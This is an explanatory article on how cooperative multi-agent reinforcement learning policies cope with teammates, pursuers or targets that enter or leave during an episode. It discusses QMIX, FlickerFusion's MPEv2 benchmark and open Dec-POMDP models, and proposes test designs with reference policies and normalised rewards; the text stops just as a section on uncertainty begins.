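# Cooperative multi-agent policies when agents or obstacles are added or removed during an episode

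## How cooperative policies are trained, and what changes when an entity appears or leaves

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error to act as a team. Designers usually train the team with a limited number of members, opponents and obstacles. What the team has learned stays fixed after training, but these numbers can change while it is working, as when a collapsing building puts new obstacles in front of rescue robots or a vehicle joins a convoy. Nobody can retrain the team in the seconds available, so it has to rely on what it has already learned.

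### The game of Tag

*FlickerFusion* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an episode of Tag, a small simulated game in which agents move around inside a square and try to avoid being touched by pursuers. The episode starts with one agent and one pursuer, and a second pursuer enters from the edge at step 44. A path that led safely away from the first pursuer may now run straight into the second.

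The square extends from −2 to 2 in both directions, and an episode, or one complete game, lasts 200 steps. At each step, every agent chooses to stay put or move left, right, down or up. Agents start near the centre and pursuers start in the upper-left corner. Each pursuer follows a fixed rule that sends it towards the nearest agent, and does not learn.

After every step, the whole team receives a single reward. Each collision between an agent and a pursuer reduces it by 2. The penalty for an agent straying outside the square rises from 1 at the boundary to 5 at one unit beyond it and 25 at two units, where it stops growing. Nothing in Tag earns a positive reward, so a perfect episode scores zero. Each new agent or pursuer appears at a random point on one of the four edges.

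An *entity* is any teammate, opponent, target or obstacle that the agents must take into account as a separate object. An *agent* is an entity whose actions the learning system chooses, so the pursuers in Tag are entities but not agents. The *entity composition* is the number of entities of each type at a given moment, and the arrival at step 44 is a *mid-episode change* to it. Whether the new composition is familiar depends on the *training range*, the smallest and largest number of each type that the team encountered in training.

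### Training together, acting alone

An agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode. Testing runs the trained policy in episodes and measures its return. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term *zero-shot* for tests in conditions that differ from training, with no further learning and no data from the test conditions. The survey covers only single agents, but the definition also applies to teams.

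Most work on cooperative teams uses *centralised training, decentralised execution*. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can read the true state of the world and everything that every agent has observed. Once deployed, agents may have only their own sensors and poor communication. The algorithm therefore uses all the information during training, but must produce policies that need only each agent's own history of observations and actions. In Tag, decentralised execution is less restrictive than it sounds because every agent can observe the whole square, but each agent must still choose its action without knowing what its teammates are choosing at the same moment.

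Training depends partly on chance, because the networks start from random weights and the agents try random actions to discover which ones earn reward. A *random seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, and two copies of a policy that differ only in their seed can behave quite differently. The difference between their results is the *seed spread*. Samvelyan and colleagues ran each experiment five times for this reason and recommended reporting the median with the middle half of the results. Koh and colleagues also used five seeds. Using only five limits the computing needed, but gives only a rough idea of how badly a copy with an unlucky seed can perform.

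### How QMIX divides one reward among many agents

The team in Tag gets one reward, so a particular agent can't tell from it whether its own move helped. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) deals with this by learning a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow if the agents take certain actions now. Later rewards count for less. With the discount of 0.99 per step that Samvelyan and colleagues used, a collision 50 steps away counts about 60% as much as one now.

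QMIX is a compromise between two extremes. One is to estimate a value for every combination of the agents' actions, which quickly becomes impractical as agents are added. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions, and ten agents have almost ten million. The other is for each agent to learn its own values and ignore the others, but then its teammates keep changing the environment it is learning in.

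Each agent has a network that scores its own available actions from its own history. During training, a *mixing network* takes the score of the action each agent actually chose and combines these scores into one value for the team, $Q_{tot}$. The mixing must be monotonic:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a$$

If one agent's score rises and the others stay the same, the team value must not fall. Suppose the mixing network gives agent 1's score a weight of 0.5 and agent 2's a weight of 2. Agent 1 scores "left" at 3 and "right" at 1, and agent 2 scores "up" at 2 and "down" at 0.5. Left and up together give a team value of 5.5, and every other pair gives less, so each agent can find its half of the best pair from its own scores alone. If agent 1's weight were negative, choosing its highest-scoring action would lower the team value. *An Initial Introduction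 to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that choosing the best action on each local score also maximises the joint score.

The weights 0.5 and 2 change from state to state. Small additional networks, called *hypernetworks*, take the global state as input and produce the mixing network's weights, using absolute values so that no weight is negative. Rashid and colleagues chose this design because a change in the state can raise or lower the team's prospects. Feeding the state through the mixing network alongside the scores would have subjected it to the same constraint as the scores, that raising an input can never lower the output.

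Learning consists of reducing a prediction error. After each step the algorithm compares $Q_{tot}$ with a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{u}', s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ the discount, and the last term the best team value available at the next step, computed with an older copy of the networks for stability. The squared difference is the loss. Its correction runs back through the mixing network into every agent's own network, which is how a single team reward comes to adjust individual scores. Monotonicity helps here too, because the maximum over all joint actions takes only one search per agent.

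The mixing network and the hypernetworks run only during training. Afterward, each agent scores its actions and takes the best. Although a standard mixing network has one input per agent, adding a teammate at test time therefore cannot cause a failure there. Any failure must occur in the agents' own networks.

However long it trains, QMIX cannot exactly represent cases where one agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same step. For example, two agents side by side in front of a pursuer may do best to split up. It may not matter which one goes left as long as the other goes right, so the best direction for each depends on the other's choice. Even so, QMIX had the highest overall win rate in the comparison by Samvelyan and colleagues, with more than 95% on all five of their easy scenarios, and it became a common *backbone*, a base method to which researchers add remedies.

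### What an agent observes, and what it remembers

An observation in Tag is a list of entities. Each entity takes up six numbers: two for its type, two for its position and two for its velocity. Five more numbers at the end record the agent's last action. Suppose that only one agent and one pursuer are in play when the second pursuer arrives. With invented values, the agent's list at step 44 might be:

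| Entity | Type | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 1, 0 | 0.4, −0.3 | 0.5, 0.0 |
| First pursuer | 0, 1 | −0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, −0.2 |
| Pursuer entering at step 44 | 0, 1 | 2.0, −0.5 | 0.0, 0.0 |

At step 43 the observation had 17 numbers, and now it has 23. The type entries identify the new row as a pursuer like the existing one, but this helps only if the network can use an additional row.

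Some systems add an identity number for each agent. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer version of the QMIX paper, does this when all agents share one set of network weights, so that they can still behave differently. This is risky for teams that change, because if the identity is a list with one place per known agent, a sixth agent joining a team of five has no place in it. The observation that Koh and colleagues specify for Tag does not include an agent identity.

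A single observation doesn't show what happened earlier, so the agent networks in QMIX have a recurrent memory. At each step the network combines the new observation with a list of numbers carried over from the previous step (64 of them in the StarCraft experiments), uses the result to score the actions, and passes on an updated list. Samvelyan and colleagues tested the memory's contribution by training QMIX with and without it. In a battle between two equal armies of eight, the agents did not need it. In another battle, three units had to lead five stronger attackers around the map for at least 100 steps, and the agents needed memory to learn the manoeuvre properly. Units died during both battles, so entities were removed mid-episode, but none were added.

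### From dying units to arriving ones

Departures came into the field almost as a by-product of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the 2019 benchmark behind those experiments. It consists of battles in which each agent controls one unit. Every scenario fixes the starting size of both armies, for instance five marines against six, and units die during the battle. A dead agent stays in the software's list and can choose only "no-op", which does nothing. Its teammates can't tell whether it has died or moved out of range, because it disappears from their view in the same way. The benchmark is still used with fixed starting team sizes. For example, *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) uses battles of 5 against 5, 7 against 7 and 10 against 11.

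*Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) studies teams whose size and make-up vary from one episode to the next. It describes the world as a set of entities, each with a fixed type, and rebuilds QMIX around attention, a network mechanism that can take in a list of any length. The paper states that entities can become inactive during an episode, as units do when they die, but that none can be added. Its results therefore apply to episodes that start with different numbers of entities and to departures during an episode.

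Koh and colleagues (ICLR 2025) test jointly trained teams when agents, opponents or targets enter during the episode, including cases where the total exceeds any seen in training. Their method, FlickerFusion, hides some entities from each agent's observation. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues had already studied mid-episode arrivals in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020), contrary to Koh and colleagues' claim that nobody had. The 2020 experiments let teammates enter and leave without warning, with at most three agents in a team during training and up to five in testing. A later paper on the same method, *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), added partial observability and tested patterns of entry and exit not seen in training.

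But those two papers train a single learner to cooperate with unfamiliar agents whose policies it does not control, whereas Koh and colleagues train the whole team together. Joint training with arrivals is not entirely new, since Rahman and colleagues describe one of the methods they compared against as designed for joint training in open environments. Koh and colleagues add tests of jointly trained teams in which non-agent entities also arrive and the numbers exceed the training range.

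### Why an arrival is harder than a departure

When an entity leaves, the network has less to process. The software can blank out the missing entity or make the network skip it, and the weights needed for the remaining entities already exist. The policy has usually trained on the resulting mix of entities too. For example, a team that trains on five-against-six battles encounters four against six and three against two thousands of times as units fall. A departure can still do harm, because the lost teammate may have been doing something that no remaining agent does.

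An arrival can make the input larger than any the network has processed. In a plain feed-forward network, every input number has its own weights, so the six extra numbers for the new pursuer in Tag would need weights that training never set. Designers can avoid this by reserving blank slots from the start, as Rahman and colleagues did for the simpler methods in their comparison. That requires an upper limit on the number of agents, which may be unknown in a rescue or a battle. If a slot stayed blank throughout training, the network also hasn't been trained to respond when it fills.

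When the newcomer is an agent, it must also act. Koh and colleagues start its history empty when it enters. At step 44, its teammates have a memory of the previous 43 steps, including where the pursuers came from, while the newcomer has only the current snapshot. In ordinary training, all agents start together at the opening positions with empty memories, so unless training includes arrivals, the network is never trained on an empty memory in the middle of a chase.

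The older agents have a related problem, since their memories and current courses are based on the situation before the newcomer arrived. They must change direction at once when a new pursuer appears. With a new teammate, they can spread out to divide the pursuers' attention, but only if the policy responds to the newcomer.

Koh and colleagues found some evidence that the timing of an entity's arrival affects performance, separately from the number of entities. They trained models on Tag with one to four agents and one to four pursuers, then tested them in episodes that began with one of each and gained one to three entities along the way. Existing methods still did worse when entities entered during play, even though the networks had handled that many entities in training.

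## Specifying the changes a policy must withstand

Before training a team, designers have to decide which changes it should cope with. "Robust to changing numbers" is too vague a goal to train for or test, because a policy may handle the loss of a teammate well and still fail when a second pursuer arrives.

Designers should first settle which types of entity can change in number, and whether each can enter, leave or both. In a rescue, debris may fall and robots may break down, but perhaps no new robots will arrive. Designers also need to know the likely number of each type at the start and at the peak. Koh and colleagues argue that training on every possible composition is unrealistic, because nobody can know all the combinations in advance. How much this matters depends on the task. Two types with one to six entities each give 36 compositions, which a simulator can easily sample. Four types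 with one to ten each give 10,000, before considering when each entity arrives. If designers know the upper limits and have enough compute to train up to them, they should simply widen the training range.

It also matters what is known about changes in advance. A convoy may know an hour ahead that a vehicle will join, and engineers may know how often each robot fails. The agents in the tests by Koh and colleagues have neither kind of information and learn of a newcomer only when it appears in their observations.

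If the newcomer is an agent, it needs a policy. Koh and colleagues give it the policy the team learned in training. A newcomer with a different policy is a harder problem, because its teammates can't assume it will act as they would.

### Inside and outside the training range

The model that Koh and colleagues use starts from the set of all entities that could ever appear. At any step, only some of them are present, and the value of a joint action depends on which ones:

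$$Q^{\pi}(s, \mathbf{u}, E) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{u}_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ \mathbf{u}_0 = \mathbf{u},\ E_0 = E\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $\mathbf{u}$ the agents' joint action, $E$ the set of entities present, $R$ the team reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If the team and its surroundings were fixed, $E$ would never change and designers could leave it out.

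To compare training with testing, let $n_\ell(t)$ be the number of entities of type $\ell$ at step $t$. Koh and colleagues define a *domain* as a lower and an upper bound for each type, which must hold throughout every episode:

$$N_\ell^{\min} \leq n_\ell(t) \leq N_\ell^{\max} \quad \text{for every type } \ell \text{ and step } t$$

For the training episodes, these bounds are the training range. A test is *out-of-domain*, or OOD, if at least one type satisfies

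$$N_{\ell,\,\text{test}}^{\min} > N_{\ell,\,\text{train}}^{\max}$$

The out-of-domain inequality requires the test minimum to exceed the training maximum, so a test with fewer entities than training can never satisfy it. For a team trained with three to five agents, a test with six or seven is out-of-domain, but a test with one or two is not, although the team has never been so small. Designers who worry about losing entities therefore need a separate condition, that the test maximum of some entity type is below the training minimum.

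The definition also misses some increases that happen during an episode. Suppose a team trains with up to four pursuers and is tested in an episode that starts with four and adds two. Six pursuers is more than the team met in training, but the test does not count as out-of-domain because its minimum is still four. This case is probably common in practice, because people tend to deploy a team in the conditions it was designed for, and unexpected changes come later. Checking the count at every step catches these cases. An *out-of-range count* is any $n_\ell(t)$ above the training maximum, and a specification can state when it begins and how long it lasts.

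Separate bounds for each type do not specify which combinations the team has trained on. A team that trains only on equal sides, from one against one to four against four, has a training range of one to four for both types. One agent against four pursuers is within that range, but the team has never faced it. Koh and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing the number of each type separately.

### Changes in membership

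Counts can also stay the same while the team changes. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, track the *active set*, the agents present at a given step. With $I_t$ for the active set, $L_t$ for the agents that leave and $J_t$ for those that join, the update is

$$I_{t+1} = (I_t \setminus L_t) \cup J_t$$

If agents 1, 2 and 3 are active and agent 4 replaces agent 2, the next active set is 1, 3 and 4. The number of agents stays at three, so the training range does not reflect the change. But agent 4 may be slower than agent 2, or start far from the target that agent 2 was covering. Thakur and Singhal therefore record which agents leave and join, and can also record a replacement's capability and whether it takes over its predecessor's position. Designers can use the same update for pursuers or obstacles.

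*Turnover*, the joining and leaving of agents during an episode, may or may not depend on what the agents do. Thakur and Singhal assume that it is *exogenous*, meaning that once the history is known, the agents' current actions have no effect on who joins or leaves:

$$e_t \perp \mathbf{a}_t \mid h_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the turnover event, $\mathbf{a}_t$ the joint action and $h_t$ the history. Removing agents at random satisfies this assumption. A replacement schedule that sends more substitutes in difficult situations also satisfies it, because the history already includes the difficulty. The assumption fails when a robot drives into a fire and burns out, because its action caused the loss. Agents can prepare for both kinds of loss, but they can learn to prevent only those their actions cause.

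A more general model allows both kinds. Researchers usually describe a cooperative team with limited views as a *Dec-POMDP*, a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Its main components are the agents, the possible states, each agent's actions and observations, the rules by which the state changes, and a shared reward. In 2017, Cohen, Dibangoye and Mouaddib proposed the *open Dec-POMDP*, which lets the set of agents change within an episode. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) describes this model with nine components.

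$\mathcal{N}$ is the population of agents that might take part, and $\mathcal{I}$ contains the groups of them that may operate together. $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ are the states, actions and observations, $r$ is the reward, $b_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and group, and $T$ is the length of the episode. The function $\phi$ handles changes in membership along with everything else that happens between steps:

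$$\phi(s', \mathbf{o}', I' \mid \mathbf{a}, s, I)$$

This is the probability of the next state, observations and active set, given the current state, actions and active set. Only active agents act and observe. Because the next active set can depend on the current actions, the model covers removals caused by those actions, such as a robot burning out, as well as random removals.

An agent may also come back. In the wildfire task that Saleh Abadi and colleagues use, a firefighter drops out when its suppressant runs out and rejoins after refilling. It resumes with the history it had when it left, whereas newcomers in Tag start with an empty one. A specification should state whether returning agents keep their history, because that history may include fires that have since gone out.

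The wildfire task also illustrates three kinds of openness that Saleh Abadi and colleagues take from Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023). *Agent openness* means agents enter or leave, as when a firefighter goes to refill. *Task openness* means tasks appear or disappear, as when a new fire ignites. *Frame openness* means an agent's capabilities change, for example if a firefighter's hose loses pressure. The open Dec-POMDP represents only agent openness. Saleh Abadi and colleagues add task openness by including the current tasks in the state and allowing actions on a task only while it exists. They leave frame openness for later work.

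The pursuers in Tag do not fit this classification well, because they are not learning agents and it would be odd to call them tasks. Designers can include them in the state, as Saleh Abadi and colleagues do with fires, but should name them separately in the specification. A reader could not tell from "agent-open" alone whether the team can cope with more pursuers.

### Training newcomers after they join

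The zero-shot requirement rules out some otherwise effective methods, such as the one in *Transferable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Participating Agents* (Tang, Xu and Wang, 2022), which trains newcomers quickly by reusing what the existing agents have learned. Each agent computes a weighted average of the outputs of several small networks that all agents share. With $K$ such networks for choosing actions and $K$ for estimating values, a newcomer has to learn only $2K$ weights and a short list of numbers that identifies it, while the shared parts stay frozen. When an agent leaves, the others ignore it.

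Tang and colleagues tested the effect of adding agents in Finding Home, a game in which red and green agents must discover which homes are theirs and reach them without colliding. They trained two agents of each colour for 150,000 episodes, then raised the number to three or four of each. The larger teams earned high rewards after about 1,000 more episodes. Training from scratch took more than 100,000 episodes with three of each colour, and longer with four.

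The number of agents changed only between training episodes. At 25 steps per episode, 1,000 episodes amount to 25,000 steps. Saving that many training steps is a large benefit to someone who can pause and retrain, but it doesn't help an agent that enters a 200-step game of Tag at step 44.

### Knowing how likely each agent is to leave

Knowing the probability of a change in advance also makes the problem easier. Fiscko, Kar and Sinopoli (2024), in *Model-Free Learning and Optimal Policy Design in Multi-Agent MDPs*, consider a central planner that sends a control signal to each agent and knows how likely each one is to drop out. With $N$ agents, there are $2^N$ possible remaining teams (1,024 for ten agents and more than a million for twenty), so evaluating a policy on each would be impractical for large teams.

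They replace all these teams with a single Markov decision process, which they call the *robust MDP*. It keeps the states, actions and dynamics of the full team, but multiplies each agent's reward by its probability $\beta_n$ of staying:

$$r_n^R(x_n, \alpha_n) = \beta_n\, r_n(x_n, \alpha_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the agent's own state and $\alpha_n$ is the signal it receives. An agent that would earn 10 and has an 80% chance of staying contributes 8. Before any agent leaves, the planner can then use data from the full team to estimate how well a policy will do after dropout.

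This simplification requires several assumptions:

- Each agent drops out independently of the others, with a probability that the planner knows.
- Given the current state, each agent moves to its next state independently, and the signals sent to other agents do not affect that move.
- The team reward is a sum of non-negative terms, each of which depends on one agent's state and signal. An agent that has left earns nothing.
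- The remaining agents behave according to the full team's dynamics, averaged over what the missing agents might have been doing.
- Under any fixed policy, the full team settles into long-run behaviour that does not depend on where it started (*ergodicity*).

Tag violates the averaging assumption. When an agent leaves, the pursuer that was chasing it turns at once towards the nearest remaining agent. Averaging over the missing agent's possible positions would still steer the pursuer partly towards an agent that is no longer there. Spread, another game that Koh and colleagues use, violates the reward assumption. Its reward depends on the distance from each target to its nearest agent, which cannot be written as a sum of separate terms for each agent.

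"Robust" here also means only that a policy performs well on average. If ten agents each have a 95% chance of staying, there is about a 91% chance that the team loses at most one agent, so a policy could score well overall and still fail whenever four agents leave. Fiscko and colleagues cover departures only, and treat the remaining team as a new decision process. Their result therefore covers how well a policy performs after a loss, but not how a team handles the moment of departure.

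### Agents that create other agents

In some systems, the agents decide when to enlarge the team. Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026), in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give every agent a "spawn" action that creates another agent. Their model includes a function that returns the agents alive in each state. It also limits the population, and spawning at the limit has no effect. The version they study does not remove agents.

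One of Sharma and colleagues' tasks is a predator-prey game on a grid, in which two predators must be within range of a prey to capture it. Spawning a teammate carries a penalty, so the predators have to learn when another one is worth adding. Each agent's observation includes the current numbers of predators and prey to help it decide.

The agents then cause turnover themselves, so team size is part of the solution, whereas in Tag it is a disturbance imposed from outside. Because team size has a ceiling, designers know the largest possible team in advance and can train up to it, so the agents need not face a number of teammates outside the training range.

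The reward needs more care than with a fixed team. If the agents divide a fixed payoff equally, each new teammate reduces everyone's share, and the game may stop being fully cooperative. If every agent receives the full payoff for a capture, the team's total reward grows with its size even when it catches no more prey, so comparing totals between small and large teams would be misleading.

### A specification for Tag

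The counts that Koh and colleagues use for Tag, which belongs to their benchmark MPEv2, make a compact specification. They run one test in which agents enter and another in which pursuers do:

| | Training | Test with new agents | Test with new pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 1 to 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Pursuers at the start | 1 to 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Agents that enter later | 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
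| Pursuers that enter later | 1 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| Most agents at any step | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Most pursuers at any step | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Neither test removes any agents or pursuers. New ones appear without warning. New agents run the team's policy, starting with an empty history, and new pursuers follow the same fixed rule as the existing ones. The policy is not retrained.

Training uses one to four agents and one to four pursuers. Both tests have at least five of each throughout, so they are out-of-domain for both types. In training, an agent's observation has at most 53 numbers, which cover eight entities and the agent's own last action. In the tests, the observation starts at 65 numbers and grows to 71 or 77 when the newcomers enter.

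The policy therefore starts each test outside its training range. Its training does include arrivals, since one agent and one pursuer join during each episode. A low return in these tests could come from the ten entities at the start, from the later arrivals, or from both. Running the same test without arrivals would help separate the two effects. Designers who expect their team to start within its training range should also test it with four agents and four pursuers at the start, then add one or two pursuers during play so that the count leaves the range.

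## Testing a policy under mid-episode changes

Koh and colleagues built the MPEv2 benchmark by extending Multi Particle Environments, an older collection of small two-dimensional games. They chose that collection over StarCraft because it needs less computing power. Tag, Spread and Adversary come from the older collection, and Guard, Repel and Hunt are new in MPEv2.

In Spread, agents try to cover every target by having an agent close to it. Repel has the same kind of pursuers as Tag, but the agents earn reward by staying far from them. In Hunt, the agents chase fleeing opponents. In Guard, they stay close to moving targets without bumping into them. In Adversary, the opponents cannot tell targets from decoys, and the agents have to stay near the targets while luring the opponents elsewhere.

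Each game has two tests. New agents enter during the test called OOD1, and new opponents or targets enter during OOD2.

| Game | Steps | Most of each type in training | Start of both tests | Enter in OOD1 | Enter in OOD2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 200 | 4 agents, 4 pursuers | 5 agents, 5 pursuers | 1–2 agents | 1–2 pursuers |
| Spread | 100 | 4 agents, 4 targets | 5 agents, 5 targets | 1–2 agents | 1–2 targets |
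| Repel | 150 | 4 agents, 4 pursuers | 5 agents, 5 pursuers | 1–2 agents | 1–2 pursuers |
| Hunt | 200 | 4 agents, 4 opponents | 5 agents, 5 opponents | 1–2 agents | 1–2 opponents |
| Guard | 200 | 4 agents, 3 targets | 5 agents, 4 targets | 1–3 agents | 1–2 targets |
| Adversary | 150 | 4 agents, 4 opponents, 3 targets, 3 decoys | 5 agents, 5 opponents, 1–2 targets, 1–2 decoys | 1–2 agents, 1 target, 1 decoy | 1–2 opponents, 1 target, 1 decoy |

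One entity of each type enters during every training episode, and the training maximum includes it. As in Tag, the tests in the other five games start outside the training range, so they cannot separate the effect of the crowded start from that of the later arrivals.

The tests also never remove entities, although the MPEv2 software can do so during an episode. The published counts list only additions, and they omit when the newcomers enter. This timing matters because a pursuer that arrives ten steps before the episode ends has little time to do harm.

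The Tag comparison that began with one agent and one pursuer comes closer to isolating the effect of entities arriving mid-episode. Neither count could exceed four, the training maximum, so an out-of-range count cannot explain why the policies did worse when entities arrived. The mix of entities might still explain it, because one agent facing four pursuers is harder than the average training episode. To rule this out, a tester would also have to run episodes that start with the same mix that the changing episodes end with.

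### Why the raw reward misleads

Most of the reward formulas in MPEv2 add up one term per entity, so the scale of the reward changes whenever an entity arrives. A fall in reward therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the team is playing worse, even when the test uses the right episodes.

In Spread, the reward at each step is

$$R_{\text{Spread}} = -\sum_{g} \min_{a} d(a, g)$$

where $g$ runs over the targets, $a$ over the agents, and $d$ is the distance between two centres minus both radii. Each target costs the team the distance to its nearest agent. Suppose five agents are covering five targets when a sixth appears. The best they can do is to let one agent serve the two targets that lie closest together. If those are 0.5 apart, and the radii are small enough to ignore, a perfect team still loses 0.5 per step, or 25 over the remaining 50 steps. This is the situation in OOD2, where five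 agents face six or seven targets.

A team with a spare agent loses reward only while that agent travels to the new target. Once the agent arrives, it overlaps the target, so $d$ becomes negative and the target adds slightly to the reward.

Repel has the opposite problem. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{Repel}} = \sum_{p} \min_{a} d(a, p) - \sum_{a} B_a$$

where $p$ runs over the pursuers and $B_a$ is the penalty for an agent outside the square. Each pursuer contributes its distance from the nearest agent, so an extra pursuer usually adds reward. With five pursuers, each 1.5 away from the nearest agent, the team earns 7.5 per step. Suppose a sixth pursuer comes within 1.0 of an agent, and the distances to the other five shrink to 1.4. Every pursuer is now closer than before, but the team earns 8.0.

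New agents tend to lower the reward in Repel, since a newcomer may be closer to some pursuer than any existing agent is. For the same reason, a new agent in Spread can raise the reward but not lower it, as long as the others stay where they are. The published returns fit these reward formulas. Koh and colleagues tested 13 methods, and all had lower average returns in Spread when targets entered than when agents did. In Repel, 12 had higher returns when pursuers entered than when agents did. These returns do not show that extra pursuers are easier to deal with than extra teammates.

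In Tag, the formula is

$$R_{\text{Tag}} = -\sum_{a} \left(B_a + 2\,C_a\right)$$

where $C_a$ is the number of pursuers touching agent $a$. The best possible score stays at zero however many entities there are, but the opportunities to lose points multiply. Four agents and four pursuers make 16 pairs that could collide, and seven agents and five pursuers make 35. A team that avoids each pursuer exactly as well as before will still lose more points in the larger game.

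The scoring rule in Guard changes when entities arrive. The reward counts each target's distance to its nearest $i$ agents, where $i$ is the number of agents divided by the number of targets, rounded up. With five agents and four targets, $i$ is 2, and the reward subtracts eight distances. When a fifth target enters, $i$ drops to 1, and the reward subtracts only five. The reward can therefore jump even if no agent has moved.

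Averaging removes some of these effects. The reward in Hunt already divides the distances by the number of opponents or agents. Testers can do the same for the other games by reporting the average distance per pursuer in Repel or the share of targets covered in Spread. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for teams whose members, tasks or capabilities may change. Its organisers made a similar move in 2026, adopting more task-centred metrics to make the results easier to interpret. But an average doesn't account for a game that has become harder, as when five agents are left with six scattered targets and cannot cover them all however well they play.

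### Comparing with a reference policy

To find out how much harder the task has become, testers can train a second policy, the *reference policy*, under the test conditions. It uses the same learning method and network architecture as the policy under test, but its training includes the larger numbers of agents or obstacles and the mid-episode arrivals. The difference between the two policies' returns under the test conditions is the *shortfall*, the part of the lost return that better training could have avoided.

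A reference policy only has to be trained on the few compositions in the test, so it doesn't matter how many others are possible. It is used only for measurement and never deployed, so training it on the test compositions does not break the zero-shot condition for the policy under test.

The reference team's performance is limited by its learning method and training time, and larger teams may take longer to train. If the reference has not finished learning, the shortfall will look too small. Testers should keep training it until its return levels off, and question the reference if the policy under test beats it. They should also report the shortfall as a difference, not a percentage. In Tag, where a good team scores close to zero, a fall from −1 to −2 is a 100% deterioration but amounts to half a collision.

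### Separating number from timing

A two-by-two test separates the effect of an unfamiliar number of entities from the effect of entities arriving mid-episode. The final number of entities is either inside or outside the training range, and either all of them are present from the start or some arrive midway.

Suppose a Tag team has trained with one to four agents and one to four pursuers. Every test episode has four agents. Half of the episodes end with four pursuers and half with six. Within each half, the last two pursuers either start with the others or enter at step 100. The tester places these two at random points on the edge in both cases, so that where they start does not depend on when they enter. Only the last 100 steps count towards the score, because before then the episodes with late arrivals have fewer pursuers and are easier.

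The following returns are invented:

| Pursuers in the last 100 steps | Last two pursuers | Policy under test | Reference policy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (in range) | Present from the start | −10 | −8 | 2 |
| 4 (in range) | Enter at step 100 | −15 | −10 | 5 |
| 6 (out of range) | Present from the start | −30 | −18 | 12 |
| 6 (out of range) | Enter at step 100 | −48 | −21 | 27 |

The policy's return falls by 38 points from the easiest case to the hardest. The reference's return also falls, by 13 points, so about a third of the policy's drop reflects a harder game. The other 25 points are the increase in the policy's shortfall against the reference, from 2 to 27.

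An unfamiliar number alone accounts for 10 of these points, since the shortfall rises from 2 to 12 when all six pursuers are there from the start. An arrival within the training range accounts for another 3. The remaining 12 points appear only when the two changes coincide. This hypothetical team copes reasonably well with arrivals as long as the numbers are familiar, so widening its training range would probably help more than giving it more arrivals of the kind it already handles. The −48 in the last row would not have been enough on its own to show which remedy to try.

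The 12-point result is calculated from eight averages, each with its own error. If each average had a standard error of 3 and the errors were independent, the result would have a standard error of about 8.5, which is too large to conclude much. Testers can reduce it by running the same trained copies in all four kinds of episode, with the same starting positions and entry points, and calculating the differences separately for each copy.

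### Testing removals

The same design works for departures. The tester removes two of four agents at step 100 and compares the rest of the episode with one that had two agents from the start. If the results differ, the team has trouble adjusting to the loss, beyond the effect of having fewer members. If the team never trained with fewer than three agents, the episode also tests a team size below the training range.

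Raw reward is just as unreliable here. Removing two of four agents in Tag halves the number of pairs that can collide, so the return may improve simply because there are fewer agents.

The effect of a departure also depends on which agent leaves. In Spread, the team's return may not drop at all if the agent was beside a teammate, but it may drop sharply if the agent was the only one near a remote target. Removing agents at random measures the average drop. To find the worst case, the tester can save the simulator state just before the departure, run the rest of the episode once for each agent that might leave, and record the lowest return.

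Other benchmarks already include agents that leave mid-episode. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (2025) describes a cybersecurity track in which defenders enter and leave unpredictably, and a wildfire track in which both the available agents and the tasks change. The organisers measured each policy's average performance, how well it maintained that performance as they varied the amount of change, and how it responded when agents or tasks became available or unavailable.

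### The reward around the moment of change

A plot of the reward at each step shows how the team responded to a change better than a total over the episode, or even over its second half. Because arrivals happen at different times, the tester should line up the episodes by the moment of change before averaging them. Otherwise, sharp drops at different steps, such as step 30 in one episode and step 70 in another, average out to a shallow dip across the whole curve.

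Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new target enters Spread halfway through a 100-step episode. One policy earns 1.0 per step less than the reference for ten steps and then matches it. Another earns 0.2 per step less for all the remaining 50 steps. Both lose 10 points in total, but the first policy reacts late and then finds a good arrangement, which the second never does. In a rescue, a ten-step delay might be fatal or might not matter, so designers need to decide in advance how large a drop in reward they can accept and how quickly the team must recover.

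The curve should begin about 20 steps before the change. If the policy is already behind the reference before the change, the arrival did not cause the whole shortfall. In games such as Tag, where most steps have no collision, a readable curve needs many episodes, perhaps hundreds. Running them requires only a simulator and no further training.

### Four meanings of uncertainty

Koh and colleagues report that, in their tests, existing methods become more uncertain and receive less reward. In this field, "uncertainty" can refer to four different things, each with its own measurement and remedy.

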